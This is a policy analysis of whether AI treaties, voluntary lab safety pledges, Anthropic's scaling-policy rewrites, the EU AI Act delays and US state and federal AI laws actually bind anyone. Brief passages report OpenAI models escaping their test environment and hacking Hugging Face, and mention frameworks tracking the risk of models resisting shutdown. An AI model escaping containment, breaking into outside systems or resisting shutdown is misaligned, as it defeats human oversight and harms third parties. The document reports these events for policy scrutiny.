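R Street cites Japan as an example of a country leaving a treaty. In 1934 Japan gave notice that it would withdraw from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited battleships, after the other signatories had spent years designing their fleets around those limits. As an example of cheating, R Street cites the Soviet Union, which joined the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 while secretly building one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history. R Street thinks cheating would be even easier with AI. Inspectors could measure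 a battleship, but "there is no equivalent of naval tonnage" for a model, and a research programme that obeys a treaty looks just like one that breaks it.

The historical cases support R Street less than it suggests. The naval treaty required two years' notice of withdrawal, so its limits bound Japan until the end of 1936, and the other navies had time to react. The US Navy was still below its own treaty limit in 1934, mostly because Congress had been unwilling to pay for the ships. The Biological Weapons Convention has never had an inspection system, so Soviet cheating on it is a good reason to insist on verification in any AI treaty, which is close to what the senators were asking for.

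The main disagreement is over whether anyone can verify a limit on AI. R Street is right that counting a model's parameters would reveal little about what it can do. But very large training runs need data centres full of advanced chips, which use a lot of power and are hard to hide completely. Researchers have proposed using chip records and inspections to check how much computing power a developer has used. No government has yet shown that such a system works against determined cheating. Better training methods also keep reducing the computing power needed for a given result, so a cap that inspectors could verify today might not restrain much in three years.

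At the UN Security Council that week, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a sequence that falls between the two positions. Roytburg reports that he wanted governments to begin with narrow promises every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build ways to check each other's compliance, and then create a global alert system. Washington and Beijing have started with the alert system, which needs less verification than a limit on development would because both want to avoid an accidental crisis.

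The administration has so far done roughly what R Street recommended, with a crisis channel and an informal understanding on military AI. R Street sees the ease of leaving as a benefit, because the United States gives up nothing if China breaks its word. But the 1963 hotline, which R Street cites as an example of useful talk, began with a signed memorandum and a technical annex. Signing a document that specifies who answers the line, and how quickly, would not limit anyone's AI models.

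### The Council of Europe's binding treaty

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, produced the first binding international treaty on AI. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law opened for signature on 5 September 2024. The United States, the United Kingdom and the EU signed that day. Canada and Japan followed in February 2025, while China took no part.

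A country that joins the convention must ensure that its public authorities use AI in ways consistent with human rights. It must also assess the risks of AI systems and give people a way to challenge serious violations. Each country can either apply the convention's rules to private companies or take other suitable measures, a flexibility that American negotiators had pressed for. The convention excludes national defence and lets governments exempt national security work, so it would not cover the subject that Trump and Xi discussed in Shenzhen.

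The convention enters into force about three months after five signatories, at least three of them Council of Europe members, have ratified it. At the end of 2025, almost 16 months after it opened for signature, it apparently had no ratifications. The Bletchley governments, by contrast, could start work on their promises the day they announced them. Until a treaty is ratified, signing it commits a government to little more than a summit declaration does.

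President Biden's administration signed the convention but did not send it to the Senate before he left office, and President Trump has shown no interest in ratifying it. Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI. A country that has signed a treaty has a duty not to undermine its purpose while ratification is pending, but it can end that duty by announcing that it does not intend to join. The George W. Bush administration did this in May 2002 with a short letter about the treaty that created the International Criminal Court.

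Ratification would not make American membership permanent either. Any party can leave the convention on about three months' notice, whereas the United States must give a year's notice to leave the World Health Organization.

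## Safety promises made by AI companies

AI companies can drop voluntary commitments without notice, but they have rarely done so openly. They have mostly left their promises to governments in place and rewritten the internal policies that implement them.

### What the companies promised, and to whom

The Biden White House obtained the first set of promises in July 2023 from seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta. Each company promised to have its own staff and outsiders try to make a new model do dangerous things before releasing it, a practice called red-teaming. The companies also promised to share what they learned about risks with one another and governments, guard their models' weights against theft, and reward outsiders who reported flaws. Four further commitments were to mark AI-made sound and images, publish each model's abilities and limits, research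 risks to society, and work on problems such as climate change and cancer. Eight more companies joined in September 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024.

The White House set up no way to check whether the companies kept their safety commitments. *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), an Associated Press report published by PBS, noted that the commitments called for some outside oversight but did not specify who would do the auditing.

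Britain and South Korea obtained the second set of promises at the Seoul summit in May 2024. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists the 16 original signatories, which included the main American labs, Samsung, France's Mistral, the Emirati company G42 and China's Zhipu. Each promised to publish a safety framework explaining how it measures severe risks and at what threshold it would consider them intolerable. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* quotes the companies' pledge to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below that threshold. The companies were to release their thresholds before the French summit of February 2025. The law firm Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* notes that each company decides for itself which risks are intolerable.

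Both sets of promises outlasted the governments that asked for them. The White House commitments were to remain in effect until regulations covering "substantially the same issues" came into force, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023). Their end date therefore depended on legislation, not on who was president. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) notes that President Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025 but did not undo the company commitments. In Britain, the Conservatives lost power six weeks after the Seoul summit. The official British page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), added signatories in February 2025 under the Labour government, bringing the total to 20. South Korea's president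 during the summit was later removed from office, with no visible effect on the commitments.

A company's safety promise can easily survive an election, because the winner did not make it and cannot revoke it. But the election can still change how much the company fears the consequences of breaking it. A White House that had lost interest in the 2023 commitments was unlikely to complain if a company ignored them.

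The Trump administration eventually obtained a set of its own. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Mascellino (2026) describes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord calls on companies that train frontier models to have four layers of control:

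1. Internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor that checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and makes sure somebody fixes the problems.

The companies have now agreed to outside audits, which addresses part of the 2023 complaint. But the auditor reports to the company's own board, and the accord creates no regulatory requirement. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called the accord "morally binding".

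### Which promises the companies kept

Wang and colleagues made the most thorough check of the White House commitments. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. Two researchers separately judged each of the 16 companies on every indicator. They initially agreed on 363 of the 480 judgements (76%), and the whole team settled the rest. The team counted only evidence that the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024.

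The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple, the last to sign, scored 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%.

These scores measure what companies have disclosed, not necessarily what they have done. A company could have excellent defences against the theft of its weights and score zero because it said nothing about them. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on protecting weights, and the average was 17%. (The paper also gives an average of 22.9%, but that cannot be right. No company scored above 67%, so with only five scoring above zero, the average could be at most 21%.) Secrecy may be sensible here, since describing defences publicly could help a thief. Still, every weight-security indicator was met by at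 least one company, so the others could probably have disclosed something.

High scores can mislead as well. The companies averaged 92% on marking AI-made sound and images, but half of them had no model that produced either and got the points automatically. The other eight averaged 84%. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which they would have done anyway to sell the models. Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges require companies to report what they changed as a result, because nobody can tell from the present scores whether the commitments changed the companies' behaviour.

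The companies most clearly broke their promises to publish information. Even OpenAI, the top scorer, received no credit for reporting its flagship model's limitations or suitable uses, though the companies had promised to publish both.

Some commitments were too vague to assess. Companies agreed to "empower" their trust and safety teams and to protect children, without saying what either would involve. Meta received the point for protecting children because of its work with child-protection groups, although its encrypted messaging prevents the detection of abuse material.

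The Seoul commitments are easier to check because anyone can see whether a company has published a framework. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research institute GovAI, counts 12 companies with frameworks as of early 2026, so at least eight of the 20 signatories had none. Some companies published late. xAI released a draft in February 2025 and promised a revised version within three months, but took six. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025, about three weeks before publishing any safety documentation for it. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promise to be transparent. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments.

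In late 2025 Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a French nonprofit, graded the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied its rivals' best practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. One of the most common gaps was the lack of a defined capability level at which the company would pause development, although the signatories had promised something close to this in Seoul.

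| Promise | Made to | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Report what models can do | White House | Kept by all 16 companies |
| Mark AI-made sound and images | White House | Mostly kept by the eight companies with such models |
| Report models' limitations | White House | Missed by some, including OpenAI |
| Publish a safety framework | Britain and South Korea | Kept by at most 12 of 20 signatories, some of them late |
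| Reward outsiders who report flaws | White House | No public evidence for half the companies |
| Protect model weights | White House | No public evidence for 11 of 16 companies |
| Empower safety teams, protect children | White House | Never checkable as worded |
| Do not develop or deploy a model above the risk threshold | Britain and South Korea | Hardly checkable, since each company sets and can move its own threshold |

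### How the companies rewrote their frameworks

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, eight months before the Seoul summit. The company promised "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safety measures that would keep the risks acceptable (quoted in Williams and Freund). Anthropic would have to pause if a model was about to reach a dangerous level of ability before the protections for that level were ready.

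That promise lasted two years and five months. Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, removed the language that implied a pause. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from a more ambitious list of recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) says of these recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The measures that moved from commitment to recommendation include defences strong enough to stop a hostile government from stealing a model's weights.

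Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. The danger to the world depends on what every developer does, so if one stopped to improve its safeguards while the others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace of development. The company that stopped would also lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic acknowledges that this has not yet happened, but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

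A second reason, Williams and Freund report, is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to find that a model had crossed a threshold, because such a finding could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause. This incentive could have made the company's risk assessments less honest, even though the policy was meant to make the company cautious.

Anthropic's old promise was also weaker than many people thought. A footnote in the first version let the company loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer being about to cause a catastrophe. The second version, in October 2024, widened this to cover any rival that was about to reach one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite, stressed in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the company had always been able to revise the policy.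 He conceded that readers could easily have seen the policy as "binding ourselves to the mast".

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later came to accept it. They worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because admitting in a report that the risk is too high would cause a much smaller scandal than breaking an explicit promise to pause. But they had never thought Anthropic likely to pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a strict one that the company would not follow. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised to publish a report every three to six months on the risks of its models, including some that it uses only internally.

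The argument is reasonable as a judgement of one company, but it offers little comfort to a government that was relying on the pledge. If a company may drop a promise because it probably would not have kept it, the promise never gave others any assurance.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind made some of their safeguards conditional on what rivals do a year earlier. OpenAI's December 2023 framework let it deploy a model only if the model's risk, after safeguards, was "medium" or lower. The April 2025 version lets it release highly capable models with sufficient safeguards, and adjust those requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, and would announce any adjustment publicly. Google DeepMind said in its February 2025 framework that some of its safeguards would do society little good unless other developers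 used them too, and that its own adoption of them may depend on whether others adopt them.

Companies both dropped and added risks in these revisions. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk in April 2025, but Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own list that September, along with the risk that a model might resist attempts to shut it down.

All three companies have therefore reserved the right to do less if their rivals do less. The Seoul commitment contains no such exception. None of the three withdrew from the commitment or asked Britain and South Korea to change its text. They did not have to, because the signatories had promised to follow thresholds that they chose themselves.

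Revisions have also become more frequent. Anthropic issued four versions of its policy in the first two and a half years and five between February and July 2026, according to the document's changelog. The threshold for AI that speeds up AI research changed repeatedly. The 2025 version set a first threshold at a model that could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. Under Version 3.4, the threshold is met if a model can replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles for reasons that probably include automation.

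METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data this autumn and estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. Its researchers thought AI was responsible for much of the increase. That seems close to the second part of the threshold, though the policy uses a broader measure of progress and leaves the decision to Anthropic.

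### Anthropic's training delay

On 30 November 2026, nine months after removing the pause from its policy, Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, announced the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay that also proposed AI legislation (Amodei, 2026). The company wanted better security for the model's weights and better alignment, meaning that the model reliably behaves as its makers intend. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. The company will extend it if safety progress is not good enough by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

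Amodei also promised that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. This is meant to slow the loop in which AI systems help build their successors. He called the delay an experiment and a "first small step".

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates how long these measures would delay AI progress, using a model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the model, the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks this figure is slightly too low. If Anthropic kept to the 14-day wait throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, the wait would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks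 and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks.

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same group's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers can keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had argued in September that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the danger. Both estimates come from one model of an event that has never happened, so the exact numbers deserve little confidence, but the 37-day estimate would have to be too low by a factor of ten to reach a year.

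Amodei calls the six-week delay very substantial, since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. For a company three months ahead of its nearest rival, six weeks is nearly half the lead. The delay can therefore set Anthropic back considerably and still make little difference to when dangerous AI arrives. In his response, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026) dismisses the offer because it is small, but it is at least some evidence that Anthropic will give up something for safety.

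Anthropic delayed training even though no policy required it to and the February rewrite had removed its pause commitment. The company's current leaders made that decision, and they could just as easily have decided the opposite.

### What can hold a company to its word

Nobody can sue a company simply for breaking a voluntary commitment, because the commitment is not a contract with the government or the public. But the FTC can still treat a false public promise as a deceptive practice, as it did with Facebook's privacy claims, and most state attorneys general have similar powers.

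Securities law gives shareholders a comparable remedy. Under the Securities Act of 1933, a company that sells shares to the public is liable for false statements in its offering documents that would matter to investors, even if the mistake was innocent. For later statements, investors generally have to prove that the company knew a statement was false or was reckless about it, and that they lost money as a result. Anthropic has been subject to both rules since its shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia were already listed.

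A company's legal exposure from a safety pledge depends heavily on its wording. A company that writes "an independent auditor reviews every model" has made a factual claim that a plaintiff can disprove. Courts tend to dismiss claims based on vague aspirations, and a plaintiff's case is even weaker when the company describes its goals as "not hard commitments", as Anthropic does with its new safety roadmap. Warnings also reduce liability. Basu notes that Anthropic warned investors in its leaked prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

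The larger difficulty is that securities law protects investors, so if a company broke a safety promise and its profits rose, the shareholders would have no loss to claim. Shareholders could also object to a safety measure that cost them money, though they showed no sign of doing so in November, when Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the training delay.

A customer can write a safety promise into a contract and claim damages if the company breaks it. A bank might require notice of security incidents, for example, or a hospital might require outside testing. But customers bargain for their own protection, and few will pay extra to reduce a risk to everybody. Some want fewer restrictions. The Defense Department, one of the largest customers an AI company could have, tried to make Anthropic remove limits the company had set for itself.

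A company can also give somebody inside it the power to object. At Anthropic, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to represent the company's public mission, must approve a risk report if the case for going ahead rests partly on how little danger the model adds to what rivals have already released. This makes it harder for one executive to drop a commitment quietly, but it does not help if the people with authority ignore warnings. According to Basu, the New York Times reported on the day of the White House accord that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

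Reputation may be the strongest pressure. Amodei writes that when a recruit tells him a particular safety practice drew them to Anthropic, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. After a few candidates have done this, he writes, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He has an interest in telling this story, but the spread of safety frameworks from one company to 12 is consistent with his account. Reputation works best on practices that outsiders can see, which is another reason Wang and colleagues want every pledge to include public reporting.

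### Why competition works against a pledge

Concern for its reputation gives a company reason to keep a safety promise, but competition gives it reason to break one that becomes expensive. A leading lab can publish a framework with little sacrifice. Holding back a finished model would benefit its rivals and could lose it customers and investment. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI research. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means of slowing it together.

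According to Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*, when Amodei called for a slowdown in September, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly backed him within a day. Nvidia's Jensen Huang had spoken against the idea two days earlier. All of these companies except Nvidia had said they would slow down if the others did. Yet the accord they signed with President Trump later that month covered audits and oversight and set no limit on speed. An agreement among competitors to hold back their products could also break antitrust law, but a limit imposed by a government would avoid that problem.

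But the collective action argument can be used to excuse almost anything. Every leading lab can say it must keep going because the others will, which gives the others the same excuse. Williams and Freund reasonably conclude that a company that believes only common rules will work should campaign harder for them than Anthropic had. They wrote in March, before Amodei published his September and November essays. He now supports compulsory testing and wants the government to be able to block the training or release of models whose safety has not kept up with their abilities.

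### Pledges that became law

Defenders of voluntary commitments can argue that a pledge does not need to last if it leads to something stronger. The White House commitments were written to end when regulation replaced them. Williams and Freund say company safety frameworks provided a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models. Legislators could see that companies could already test for dangerous capabilities and publish the results, which made it harder for those companies to argue that complying with the law was impossible.

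The pledges probably deserve some of this credit, but the commitments that became law were mostly those that companies had found easiest to keep, such as publishing frameworks and assessing risks. Anthropic also addresses its legal duties in a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, so it can still change its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy as often as it likes.

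## Whether AI statutes last longer

Once a legislature turns a company's pledge into law, neither the company nor a new president can cancel it alone. People therefore usually suggest legislation as the remedy for fragile executive commitments. The EU, California and New York have all passed AI laws since 2024, but the record of those laws so far only partly supports that advice.

### Why repeal is difficult

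Repealing a federal statute takes majorities in both houses, the president's signature and usually 60 of the 100 senators to end debate. The Affordable Care Act, President Obama's 2010 health insurance law, survived a repeal attempt in 2017 even though Republicans held the presidency and both houses, had promised repeal for seven years, and used a budget procedure that avoided the 60-vote rule. Their bill failed in the Senate by 51 votes to 49.

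By then millions of people had insurance through the law, and hospitals, insurers and states had planned around it. AI laws could gain defenders in the same way. A company that has already paid for compliance staff has less reason to want repeal, and may want its rivals to have to pay too.

A court can also order an agency to do what a statute requires, which is why Lawfare's publisher could sue the State Department for posting international agreements late.

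But five months after the repeal failed, Congress cut the health law's tax penalty for going without insurance to zero. Although the statute still required people to have insurance, the government could no longer penalize them for not having it.

### How the EU delayed its AI Act

The EU's AI Act is the best available test because it is the broadest AI statute and legislators have already amended it. Changing it takes a proposal from the European Commission, a majority in the European Parliament, and the support of at least 15 of the 27 member governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population.

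The EU took more than three years to pass its AI Act, from April 2021 to June 2024. The act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties were due to start in stages until August 2027. Bans on a few practices, such as unfair social scoring, came first. Duties on general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, followed in August 2025.

The largest group of duties concerns "high-risk" systems, which need risk management, technical records and human oversight. Some are high-risk because of what they are used for, such as choosing job applicants or deciding who gets credit. Others are safety parts of products that the EU already regulates, such as medical devices.

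On 19 November 2025, less than nine months before the first high-risk deadline, the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed postponing these duties. The Commission wanted the new deadlines to depend on its own later decision that technical standards were ready, with a final date as a backstop. Parliament and the member governments agreed to the delay but wrote fixed dates into the law instead of letting the Commission decide how long it would last.

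The European Parliament passed the final regulation, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), on 16 June 2026, and the Council, where the member governments vote, passed it on 29 June. It took effect on 27 July, six days before the first duties for high-risk AI systems would have started.

| Duty | Original start | Start after the 2026 changes | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| First eight bans | 2 February 2025 | Same | None |
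| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Same | None |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Same | None |
| Machine-readable marks on AI content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 | 4 months |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |
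| Bans on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child abuse material | Not in the original act | 2 December 2026 | New |

The delay will also have a lasting effect, because the act exempts most high-risk systems sold before the start date unless their design later changes significantly, according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A company that starts selling a hiring tool in mid-2027 would have had to comply from the first day under the original timetable, but now may never have to if it doesn't significantly change the design. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

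Legislators softened other duties as well. Companies originally had to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it well enough, but now they have to "take measures to support" that understanding, without guaranteeing any particular level. The EU also moved machinery to a part of the act where fewer obligations apply, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

The regulation's preamble attributes the delay to late technical standards and to member states that were slow to set up their own authorities. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports, citing a European Parliament briefing, that only eight countries had told the Commission their contact point for enforcement by March 2026, seven months after the deadline. There was a reasonable case for waiting, since companies would have struggled to prove compliance without standards.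 But the governments that had missed their own deadlines also voted on the delay in the Council, and their lateness was part of the justification for it.

An executive rule can disappear faster than the EU amended its AI statute. The US Commerce Department dropped its chip-export rule with an announcement two days before companies had to comply. The EU needed eight months and votes by two institutions to change the dates in its statute, and it did so in public. It postponed only duties that had not yet started and, apart from the training duty, left almost all of companies' existing duties unchanged.

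### General-purpose models and the code of practice

The rules on general-purpose models matter most for AI safety, and their timetable did not change. Every provider of such a model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control. The act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

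Companies can show that they comply by following a code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025 with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) counted 26 early signatories, including OpenAI, Google and France's Mistral. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that opts out of a chapter loses the easier way of proving compliance on that subject.

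Signing the EU code is voluntary, as joining the Seoul commitments was. A company that abandons its Seoul pledge has no remaining obligation under it, but one that leaves the code must still meet the duties in the EU AI Act and find another way to show that it complies. The code can also change without weakening the act.

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, could only engage informally with companies during the first year, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand information, test models, order a company to reduce risks or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover. The Commission's AI Act Service Desk calls technical discussions with companies the office's "first tool of choice". If those discussions are not enough, the office may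 use its new powers but does not have to.

Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after gaining its powers. Providers of the most advanced models got extra questions about systemic risk.

A harder case had already arisen in July, when OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Gao reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the break-in from a company blog post. In October the EU was looking into incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised doubts about whether the act covers models that escape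 from testing. The doubts arise because the act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, and the legislators who wrote that exemption were thinking of models that stay in the laboratory.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission was still asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. It also describes an open letter in which civil society groups and researchers urged the EU to use its stronger powers. They objected that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, which the EU has little capacity to check. The statute has given the Commission a right to answers that no summit declaration could, but the Commission does not yet have the means to verify them.

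### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

Two American states have passed laws to enforce the safety frameworks that companies once published voluntarily. California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The company chooses most of the framework's content but is legally required to follow it.

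California's SB 53 requires an AI lab to keep the promises in its current framework but does not stop it from weakening them later. Suppose a lab's framework promises that outside experts will check whether each new model can help with biological weapons before release. If the lab skips the check, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million without having to show that the lab deceived anybody. The lab can still delete the promise, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

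The law also requires companies to report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger, and protects employees who report serious dangers.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December only after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's. Companies will have 72 hours to report an incident, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The duties start on 1 January 2027.

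These state penalties are small for the companies they cover. A lab with annual revenue of $50 billion would risk up to $1.5 billion under the EU's 3% rule, 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation. The state laws probably have more effect through the disclosures they require than through fines.

The Trump administration has tried to get rid of state AI laws. An executive order of 11 December 2025 told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and told the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered too burdensome. It also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from the states on that list. But a president cannot repeal a state law, so the administration has to challenge these laws in court or ask Congress to act. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* notes that the administration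 sent Congress a set of recommendations in March 2026.

The government or a company could argue in court that one state may not burden business across the country. That argument became harder in 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the farmers affected were in other states. A free speech challenge has better prospects. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they handled hate speech and misinformation, because the state was forcing them to speak on contested subjects. A lab could make the same complaint about safety reports, though a description of its own tests is closer to ordinary product information. In December 2025 xAI sued California over a separate law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data.

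Congress could end both state laws, because a valid federal statute overrides state law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove from a budget bill a provision meant to stop states from enforcing AI laws for up to ten years. In June 2026 two House members, one from each party, proposed a three-year ban on state laws governing the development of AI models, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Neither proposal became law.

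### Three proposals in Congress

The United States had no federal statute on frontier AI safety in early December 2026. Eleven AI bills got through House committees that summer, but none had reached a vote of the full House by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Congress had no consensus and that the president still opposed regulation.

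The FRONTIER Act is the oldest of the three main proposals. The version that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced in July would have required audits, incident reports and risk assessments, and set uniform national standards to avoid differing state rules (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who had supported that version, has since written a revised one. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares it with two newer proposals, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act.

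| Proposal | What companies would have to do | Who would test the models | Status on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Undergo evaluation, but with no binding federal safety standards | Independent organisations | Not law, no formal Republican sponsor |
| MONITOR Act | Get approval before releasing an advanced model | Independent organisations | Not law, Democratic sponsor |
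| SAFE AI Act | Meet government safety standards, and accept liability for harm their models do to third parties through unintended actions | Government evaluators inside the companies | Discussion draft, one Republican backer |

All three proposals would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, so the main proposals in Congress no longer threaten the laws California and New York have passed.

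The SAFE AI Act would also provide the legal basis that a promise to China to cap American training runs now lacks. It would let CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities, or how much computing power and other resources go into them. But the draft would not require CAISI to set these limits, so a later president who disliked the promise could decline to use them without changing the statute.

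Another weakness is that most of SAFE would take effect slowly. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most other measures would start 18 months after the law passed. The White House, by contrast, has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, about three months after the companies signed its accord. The delay would also leave the law open to change before it took effect, when it would be most vulnerable. The EU postponed its high-risk rules before they started, New York's legislators weakened the RAISE Act before it applied to anyone, and Colorado postponed its 2024 law on discrimination by AI systems from February to June 2026, months before the original deadline. If Congress passed SAFE in the summer of 2027, most of it would start around the beginning of 2029, as the next president took office.

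Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced. Democrats won both houses in November, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres, Uuk notes. To enact a bill, they would still need President Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto. A bipartisan bill might get further. Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune, the Senate Republican leader, were working on one in September, according to LaCasse in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

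### How a statute weakens without repeal

A government that dislikes a statute can stop enforcing it. In April 2024 Congress ordered TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to American app stores. Large majorities of both parties voted for the law, and the Supreme Court upheld it unanimously in January 2025, two days before it took effect. The day after the law took effect, President Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce it. The law allowed only one 90-day extension, under strict conditions, but the president kept renewing the pause for a year, until a sale closed in January 2026.

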